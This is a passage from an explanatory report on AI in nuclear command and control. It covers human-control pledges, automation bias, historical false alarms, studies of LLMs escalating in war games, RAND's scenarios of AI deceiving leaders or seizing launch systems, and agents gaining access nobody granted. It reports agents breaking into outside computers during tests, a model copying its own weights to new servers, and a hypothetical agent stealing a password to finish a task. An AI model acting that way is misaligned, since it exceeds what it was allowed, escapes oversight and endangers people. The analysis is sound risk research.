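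Perimeter is also the best evidence that a government would consider automating a launch. Soviet leaders automated at least part of the process because they understandably feared losing the ability to retaliate. A state with few weapons and vulnerable headquarters might have the same fear today.

### Promises to keep people in control

When governments state their position on AI and nuclear weapons, they usually promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make any decision to use the weapons. The US Department of Defense distinguishes this from a human *on* the loop, who watches an automatic process and can stop it but need not approve each step. With a human *out of* the loop, the process runs without human involvement.

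The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists countries' promises to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons use. All five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have made one, and so has India. Pakistan supports the principle and urges others to endorse it. The list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The wording of the promises matters because some cover only the decision, while others also cover the information behind it.

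| Source of the promise | Wording | Covers information given to leaders? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear | National policy |
| US, British and French paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Political pledge |
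| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Yes | National policy, which a later president can replace |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Joint statement, not a treaty |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not in these words | Statement of policy in a statute |
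| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No | Diplomatic statement |
| US report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Statement of national policy |
| Russian report for the NPT conference, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Statement of national policy |

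If an AI system wrote the assessment that persuaded a president to launch, that would be compatible with the statement by Biden and Xi, since a human would still have made the decision. It would be harder to reconcile with the 2022 posture review, which promises human involvement in every action critical to "informing" the president. But the review doesn't specify what the person involved must understand, how much time they must have, or whether they must be able to check the AI system's work.

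Only section 1638 is law, and it is weak because it states a policy using the word "should". Members of both houses had introduced a stronger bill in 2023 that would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

The other promises depend on who is in office. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, although its 2026 report to the NPT conference kept the commitment to a human in the loop. China's position has become vaguer since Xi's meeting with Biden. In a November 2025 white paper, it called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without saying that these include nuclear ones.

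Russia has insisted on human involvement in its own forces, but in 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection is self-serving but correct. The nuclear states have not agreed on a definition of human control, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major ones about how to put it into practice.

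Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over the entire command system, not merely the decision to fire. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions are not binding.

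The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained.

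It is less clear why they voted this way. On the same day, the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats had said the broader text risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards centralised global control of the technology. Klare treats the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that view but does not report a separate explanation for it.

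Britain and France are very unlikely to have objected to human control itself, since the resolution mentions their own pledge to maintain it. They may have disliked being told to open their command systems to wider scrutiny, but that is a guess. The votes are stronger evidence that nuclear states oppose outside supervision than that they want machines to launch their weapons.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control of all weapons, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

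### What the person in the loop sees

Critics of these promises agree that a person should decide, but doubt that this is enough; Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". A president who has never seen the raw sensor data has to rely on how other people and machines interpret it. If an AI system filters the warnings, estimates the enemy's intentions and draws up the options, it may largely determine the decision before the president makes it.

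People under stress also tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that AI "may create false confidence" among leaders when it combines many sources into a single picture of a conflict. Williams argues that if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up, it isn't clear what control they have left.

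Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Let O be the event that warning officers wrongly accept a false alarm, and let L be the event that the leader orders a launch because of it. The chance that a false alarm gets past both is

P(O and L) = P(O) × P(L given O)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers wrongly accept one false alarm in 100, and that a leader who weighs the evidence separately would act on one in 100 of those. One false alarm in 10,000 would then lead to a launch. If the leader instead trusts the same AI-generated account of the situation that misled the officers, the leader could act on nearly every false alarm they accept, and the rate could approach one in 100. Both cases have a human in the loop, but the leader's review adds safety only if the leader sometimes rejects alarms that the officers accept.

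Conventional war offers some evidence that people may stop disagreeing with AI systems. Ford cites press reports that Project Maven, an American system that identifies targets, let an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. One account described operators clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, likewise describe officers who became a "rubber stamp". Ford says he can't judge these reports from outside and that both systems may work very well. A nuclear decision also differs from approving one target among thousands, since a president would presumably give it full attention, if only for a few minutes.

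In reply to the wider worry, Ford argues that leaders have every reason to keep this power. A leader who automated the launch decision would give up the greatest power of the office and might die because of a software fault. If leaders would refuse to give any decision to a computer, he argues, it is presumably this one. He considers the agreement between Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit" because they promised not to do something that neither wanted to do.

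This is a good argument against the idea that governments will casually put AI in charge of their missiles. It does not answer Kimball's point, because a leader can refuse to give up the authority to launch and still depend on a machine for the facts. Ford accepts that people may in effect hand over their judgement in this way, but says critics should compare AI with the present system, not an ideal one. A president today may have a few minutes, a short list of options and whichever advisers can get to a phone, and a good AI tool might allow more thought.

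He may be right about a tool that works out the consequences of options the president asks about. The case is weaker for a tool that judges whether an attack is under way. Engineers have almost no real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, so it would be most likely to fail in the unfamiliar situation its owners bought it for.

Ford also makes an exception to his rule. Once a full-scale nuclear war has begun, a government may try to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before they can be fired, a strategy called damage limitation. Speed would then matter more than judgement about the other side's intentions, and Ford sees "some logic in fully autonomous AI nuclear warfighting" under those conditions. He compares it to a warship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The comparison is strained, because the gun destroys missiles, whereas a nuclear weapon may destroy a city.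 It also holds only if somebody has correctly established that the full-scale war has begun.

Demand for an automatic launch system may be falling in the United States. Kimball's August letter describes an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation. The review would also create more options for limited nuclear use, which could make complicated advice from AI more attractive.

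### Firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and staff of AI companies met near Rome and issued the Rome Declaration, an appeal to governments, AI developers and researchers to act now against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. It has no legal force. Kimball, who spoke at the meeting, proposed more specific measures, which he calls "firebreaks", after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading.

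The simplest safeguard is to physically separate AI that helps with early warning from the equipment that authorises a launch, so that no fault or intruder in the warning software could send a launch order. Kimball would also add automatic blocks to command systems, so that nothing leading to nuclear use could proceed without human approval. He would keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets, both in peacetime plans and during a war.

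The physical gap would be strong protection against a machine launching missiles by itself. It would protect much less against a machine that misinforms people, because an officer could read a false warning and pass it on to the president by telephone. Kimball's proposed ban on AI targeting would remove one source of influence but would not stop false warnings. His most useful proposal for this problem may be that nuclear states abandon plans for prompt retaliation, because a leader who can wait an hour has time to find out whether the missiles were real.

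States would also struggle to check one another's firebreaks. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a warning program is wired to a launch system. Kimball suggests regular reports to an international group of experts, but these would depend largely on what governments chose to disclose. His later editorial in Arms Control Today, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), proposes technical talks among the nuclear states as a start.

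A country can carry out a fail-safe review without anyone else's agreement. Such a review is a thorough, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved roughly as designed, that engineers could test it properly, and that human judgement remained central. She argues that all of these assumptions may no longer hold.

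The reviewers would first have to find the AI, including any that came in through commercial software or conventional systems. They would then have to work out how its errors could affect a launch decision. Few people are qualified to do this. Williams observes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many of those who run nuclear forces don't understand advanced AI.

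## Could AI bring about a nuclear launch while people keep the decision?

A president could keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still order a launch because of something an AI system wrote, showed or left out. This danger gets less attention than the danger of a machine seizing the missiles, and the RAND study covers both.

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. In the first, a government deliberately puts AI models into its nuclear decision-making, which RAND thinks could lead to nuclear use in the near future, according to The Sociable. In the second, AI deceives the people who have authority to launch, either with "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an enemy that convince leaders a strike is necessary, or with "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data or signals. In the third, AI takes control of nuclear systems without authorisation. RAND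 associates this with a future in which AI is already part of the decision chain and safeguards are weak, so AI might gain access by building on access that people had granted.

RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. But that finding depends partly on how many people would survive a nuclear war, and it does not estimate how likely a launch is. Even critics who thought the report much too optimistic read it as treating deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

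### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

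The more famous alarm came on 26 September 1983. A new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to decide what to tell his superiors. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was relatively untested. In an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians also told him they could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight passing through clouds had set off the alarm, and his superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

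Petrov's reasoning fits a standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds of a real attack = [P(attack) × P(this alarm if attack)] / [P(no attack) × P(this alarm if no attack)]

Officers who saw the same warning could judge it very differently, depending on what they believed about the system and about how an attack would begin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000. An officer who believed that every attack would set off the system, and that it gave a false alarm only one night in a million, would put the odds at about 100 to 1 in favour of a real attack. An officer who knew the system was new, and expected a false alarm one night in 1,000, would put the odds at 10 to 1 against. If he also thought that only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, he would put them at 1,000 to 1 against.

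A computer could do this calculation too, if its designers gave it the right numbers. But the designers of the Soviet system did not know that sunlight could fool it. Petrov didn't know either, but he had general reasons to distrust new equipment and to doubt that a war would start so oddly. An AI system that had learned only from earlier alarms might have had no such reasons for doubt. Chatham House adds that it's difficult to explain how neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, reach their decisions. An officer who doubted such a system's warning would have trouble finding out what it was based on.

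Two successes don't show how often people would get this right. Another officer might have passed the warning on, as the protocol required. In both cases, the alarm was rejected by officers and not by the American president or the Soviet leader. The officers' job was to interpret the sensors, which is the work AI is now most involved in. If a machine had held Petrov's post and reported an attack, the Soviet leadership would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a false warning.

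### Trust and time

Automation bias can lead people to act on a computer's wrong answer that they would have questioned if a colleague had given it, or to miss something important because the computer did not flag it. For example, an officer might accept a false alarm, or a president might never ask about a fact that an AI-written summary left out.

The bias can get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new. An officer who had used the same system for ten years without a false alarm would have had less reason to hesitate. Cutting false alarms from ten a year to one would double the number that officers believed if they then believed one in five instead of one in a hundred.

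Lack of time adds to the problem because it leaves less opportunity to check an answer before accepting it. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer, an American writer on war and technology, estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response. Newer hypersonic weapons could reduce this to less than ten minutes, because they use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences and are therefore detected later. Leaders also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Singer writes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but had time to drop them.

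Leaders may also feel rushed because of what they think the other side's AI can do. In the World Economic Forum article about Petrov, Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, warns that new AI capabilities might convince people they will lose if they hesitate, which "could give them itchier trigger fingers". In that case, AI would make war more likely without malfunctioning or deceiving anyone, and possibly without being as capable as people feared.

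### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can recommend a response to an attack, whereas the warning computers of 1979 and 1983 could only report one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined what such models would do in a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

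One of the two countries had better technology and many more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The games used seven scenarios, including a contest over rare minerals, a test of an alliance and a threat to overthrow the government. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could wait for the other's move before choosing its own.

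The models chose from a ladder of 30 steps, which Payne adapted from the cold war strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The last ten were nuclear, beginning with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" and ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also included accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear step, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher.

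In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the step for a limited nuclear strike. The table restates Payne's percentages for each model as counts out of 14 appearances, which include both sides of the game the model played against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear step | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
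| Threat to destroy cities, or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 95% could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above a limited strike are threats to attack cities. Only one of the all-out wars in the bottom row was a model's deliberate choice. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario in which its intelligence services reported that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of battlefield strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

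Perhaps the most worrying result is that no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest step any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

**Deadlines.** Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Having a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than that of the other models. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every game against another model without a deadline, and won 75% of its games with one. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of them with one.

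For the first 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2's threats mostly went further than its actions. Gemini predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2's next move would be conventional. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the battlefield, and an accident escalated them into all-out war. GPT-5.2 would have appeared cautious in a test that ended at turn 18.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In two of them, the country's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

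The models usually explained their nuclear moves as ways to protect their reputation or avoid defeat. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote, "I cannot afford to appear weak". Gemini wrote that crossing the nuclear threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". In another game, it threatened the enemy's cities, writing "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 described the strikes on the 19th turn as "strictly limited to military targets". None of the models expressed horror at using nuclear weapons, although GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to spare civilians.

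Payne suggests two explanations. Language models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, or the human taboo on nuclear weapons may be weaker than it seems, since history includes only crises that ended without their use. He also suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training, in which human raters reward cautious answers, but he can't confirm this from outside the company.

The models' explanations may not be what caused their choices. Payne had them write their assessments before choosing, so that the assessments could influence the choice. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint and then did not change its behavior.

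### How much the game explains

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear weapons damaged both armies, but a side that used them could still win. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Real leaders would also have to think about their own cities, their allies and the famine that might follow. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, both sides were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

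A model that fired nuclear weapons under these conditions may have been playing the game well. But the rules can't fully explain that choice, because GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same crisis for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear step.

The results look very different when models answer separate questions instead of playing a game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half covered escalation in a crisis, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and, in some versions, added sentences about threats to its survival. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

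For each escalation scenario, the model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In one study, it reached the level of a nuclear strike every time it had a deadline, but it almost never recommended a strike in the benchmark. The difference must therefore come largely from what the researchers asked it to do.

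Part of it is simply a matter of counting. Payne's 95% refers to games, and the benchmark's 2% refers to single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent probability *p* of being nuclear use, the chance of seeing it at least once in a game would be

1 − (1 − p)³¹

With *p* at 2%, this is about 47%. To reach 95%, *p* would have to be about 9%. The models in Payne's games were still more aggressive, but by this rough measure the gap is about fivefold, while 95% is almost fifty times 2%. The choices in a game aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, so this calculation shows only how misleading it is to compare the two percentages directly. And a low rate per question may not be reassuring in a long crisis, when staff might consult a model dozens of times.

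The benchmark has a different weakness from the games. Its questions are multiple choice and end after one answer, so a model never has to respond to the consequences of its choice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine two of the listed options or attach conditions to one. Only one of the alternatives they proposed, across all the subjects, included anything nuclear.

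Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models "can be more aggressive", and point out that the game had no nuclear options. The models it tested are also now very old. The experiment is a reason to suspect that language models escalate more readily than experts do, but it can't show whether today's models would be quicker than experts to use nuclear weapons.

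### From the model to the president

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and Jensen and colleagues also oppose giving LLMs that role. Both studies matter for real decisions mainly because advice from such models could reach the people who make them.

AI could influence a president's decision to launch even if the president never consulted it. An analyst might use a model to summarise intelligence about the enemy's intentions, a planner might use one to draft options, and an adviser might read both documents and brief the president. The adviser and the president might then not know which judgements had come from a model. Geist and Lohn raised a version of this concern in their 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, pointing out that an AI system with no connection to the launchers could still advise leaders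 on whether to escalate.

The benchmark suggests that such advice would be inconsistent. Models were asked each escalation question five times and gave the same answer every time to only 43% of them. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until the model agreed. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time, five attempts give a 41% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

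The models also recommended nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the researchers don't call it bias. But if a rival's staff used a model to predict North Korea's behaviour, it might lead them to expect a nuclear threat and prepare for one in ways that alarmed North Korea.

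Jensen and colleagues worry most about threats of nuclear use. Models that so readily suggest such threats could make them seem more normal, even if the models hardly ever recommend a strike. This seems a more realistic concern than a model talking a president into all-out war.

Some researchers would welcome more of this advice. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that Payne's games offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases to work from. The simulated countries that used nuclear weapons first tended to do so when they were about to lose a conventional war, not when their survival was at stake. Their nuclear use was usually limited, and most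 wars ended in stalemate or bargaining.

Keay thinks that leaders should have maps of possible escalation based on millions of such runs, and that relying on a few historical crises is itself dangerous. He may be right, but a leader who read that nuclear strikes usually stay limited might be more willing to order one. Nobody can check that finding against a real nuclear war, and more runs would not correct a mistaken assumption in the model. Keay says that his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but nobody can check those against a real nuclear war either.

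None of these studies measured whether a leader who received a model's advice would decide differently. Jensen and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The chance that AI advice leads to a launch depends on how often the advice is bad and how often people follow it, and the experiments so far are almost entirely about the first.

### Singer's case, and the replies to it

Singer believes people will rarely follow such advice, and that fear of AI starting a nuclear war has distracted researchers and governments from more likely dangers. He cites Payne's study as an example, though he says the models reached for nuclear weapons "95% of the time" when they did so in 95% of games.

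He argues that AI is technically unsuited to nuclear decisions because it has no past nuclear war between two armed sides to learn from, and an enemy could manipulate the data it receives. Like Ford, he thinks leaders would never hand over the decision to launch, and he adds that they are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice when the two conflict. Anyone who proposed putting AI in charge would face public outrage, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power.

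His most original argument is that armed forces need AI's speed less for nuclear strikes than for conventional war. In a conventional war, they have to find and strike thousands of moving targets quickly. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, so finding them quickly matters much less. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese military had published, none of which was for nuclear decisions.

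This is persuasive about AI that selects targets or orders a launch, but less so about AI that warns of an attack, because interpreting satellite and radar signals is the kind of fast, data-heavy work that armed forces want AI to do. US Strategic Command has told Congress that it uses AI to interpret large streams of data. The number of Chinese requests is weaker evidence than it seems, since a government would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects, and a request for better radar software would not mention nuclear decisions.

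Singer also treats consulting an AI as a deliberate act by a leader, which he considers about as unlikely as handing over the decision. But most of what a president hears in a crisis comes from staff. Even a leader who trusts their own judgement over a machine's could be misled by a bad AI assessment that looks like ordinary intelligence, because they wouldn't know AI had produced it. In *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, the journalist Noor Al-Sibai reports that specialists in nuclear deterrence fear a "slippery slope" that ends with people so reliant on AI guidance that they launch when it tells them to. That is an extreme case, but it would also be dangerous for a president to take a false warning more seriously because AI had summarised it convincingly.

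The rest of Singer's article supports his critics more than its title suggests. He expects AI to make nuclear war more likely by driving an arms race, causing leaders to misjudge one another, and making weapons that leave less time to decide. He points out that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. This closely resembles RAND's "soft" disinformation, except that people were using AI to deceive, rather than an AI system acting on its own.

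If Singer is right about the third danger, hypersonic weapons, leaders will be less able to exercise the independent judgement on which his argument depends. A president with half an hour can ask who wrote an assessment, request the radar data and hear from somebody who disagrees, but one with six minutes may have to accept whatever summary is on the screen.

Singer and his critics therefore disagree more about what to do first than about the danger. Singer considers measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons largely symbolic and would limit hypersonic weapons first. Those limits would also give leaders more time to question bad advice from AI. But extra time would make little difference when an analyst relies on a model months before a crisis, because nobody is in a hurry then, and a mistaken view of the enemy can still become part of the plan.

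## Can general-purpose AI obtain access that nobody gave it?

AI systems can already obtain some access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither company had told its agents to attack those organisations. To launch nuclear missiles without authorisation, a scenario RAND considered, an AI would have to break into far better-defended systems.

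### Narrow systems and general-purpose agents

A narrow system can do harm only through the equipment it controls and the people who act on its output. Imagine a program that measures the water behind a dam and opens the gates when the level gets too high. A fault could make it flood a valley, but it could not open the gates of the next dam downstream, because nobody has connected it to them. Its owners determine most of the danger when they install it, and an inspector with a wiring diagram could list the worst things it might do. Perimeter is an extreme case, a short set of rules that is dangerous only because Soviet engineers connected it to nuclear missiles.

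A general-purpose agent might add to the inspector's list. Suppose the dam's owners use one to handle their correspondence, giving it an email account and a small budget but no connection to the gates. It might write software that gets into the control room's computers, persuade an engineer to share a password, or pay somebody to do a job for it. It could also plan ahead, taking steps that achieve nothing by themselves but make later ones easier. Whether any of this worked would depend on the agent's ability and the owners' defences, so the wiring diagram would no longer be enough to show whether the agent could control the gates.

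A simple formula captures the difference. Let X₀ be the access that people give a system at the start, and Xₜ the access it has after t steps. For a narrow system, Xₜ stays equal to X₀ until people change it. For an agent,

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ∪ G(Xₜ)

where G(Xₜ) is whatever new access the agent can gain by using the access it already has, and ∪ means adding the two together. If X₀ is empty, the agent has nothing to build on, and the total stays empty however intelligent the agent is. If X₀ contains even one useful channel, the total may grow a long way beyond it. Acquired access therefore always begins with granted access, which may be as slight as permission to send a message.

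The boundary between narrow and general AI isn't sharp. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks, but such a model can't send an email. For access, whether a system is an agent matters more than whether it is general-purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a language model only produces text, and that describing an action is different from being able to carry it out. In an agent, other software carries out the steps the model chooses and returns the results, which the model uses to choose the next step.

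### Six factors without a scale

In the same paper, from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki list what an assessor should examine when asking whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe largely on its own:

- capability, or what the system can do, where even one narrow ability may be enough if it affects a critical decision;
- autonomy, or how far it can choose and carry out actions without human approval, whether or not it does so well;
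- access, including people who act on its output;
- persistence, or how long its activity continues, whether through memory, scheduled tasks or an organisation that has come to depend on it;
- strategic competence, or how well it anticipates and adapts to people who oppose it;
- weakness of safeguards, or how poorly people test, restrict, monitor and interrupt it.

They argue that intelligence alone is not enough. A system may be excellent at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. Not every disaster requires all six factors, however. For example, a single action can do lasting harm without persistence, and an error can have enormous consequences without a strategy behind it.

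For a system acting by itself, they write the potential for serious effects as

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

where the letters stand for the first five factors in order. For a misaligned system, they add the weakness of safeguards and a term for how far its behaviour departs from what people intended.

The notation looks more precise than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki don't define g or say how to score or weight the factors, and they state that the result is not a probability. An assessor could not use the notation to decide whether a highly capable but isolated system is more dangerous than a mediocre one with administrator rights at a power company. It's also hard to imagine an incident that would prove the scheme wrong. It works best as a list of questions to ask before installing a system.

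Listing access separately from capability and strategic competence needs care when the system is a general-purpose agent, because the agent can use the other two to get more access. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that the factors are independent, but someone who scored them one at a time on the day an agent was installed might have the wrong score for access a week later.

### One model in three settings

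The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on where people put it. The table traces an imaginary model from a laboratory to a hospital's computer department. The model is good at finding faults in software, but it cheats when it can't finish a task honestly.

| Factor | Sealed test | Conversation with a hospital technician | Agent with the hospital's credentials and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
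| Capability | Finds faults in software | The same | The same, plus whatever the tools add |
| Autonomy | Answers and stops | Answers, and the technician decides what to do | Chooses and carries out its own steps overnight |
| Access | Only the testers who read its answers | One person who may follow its advice | The hospital's network, email and purchasing account |
| Persistence | Ends with the test | Usually ends with the conversation | Continues for months, with saved notes |
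| Strategic competence | Little opportunity to use it | Can adjust its arguments to the technician | Can adjust to whatever the staff do |
| Safeguards | Isolation from other computers | The technician's judgement and the company's filters | Limited permissions, monitoring and a way to stop it |

In the sealed test, the bad habit produces a false answer that the testers may not notice. In the conversation, it produces bad advice that a tired technician might act on. The agent could cheat by taking another department's password to finish its own job, even if nobody made a mistake that night. The hospital could reduce the danger by letting the agent read patient records but not change them, though the agent could still email a doctor a false summary of a record.

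Companies rely on the first column when they test a model before release. They assume that the seal holds, but it sometimes failed in 2026.

### The evidence at the start of 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In programming, they could dependably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour. Models also failed at steps they would need to take to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks of cloud-computing companies. In one laboratory study, however, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it copied them to new servers.

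In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But AI systems could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to a passage quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Researchers saw agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had already done and fail to recover from simple errors.

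All this rests on research published before December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues noted that it might quickly become outdated. The length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, repeats that AI cannot yet cause loss of control, but it cites Bengio and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent support. It also describes agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and says some scientists fear that AI systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

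The general conclusion about loss of control may still be right. The specific claim about long attacks did not survive the summer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

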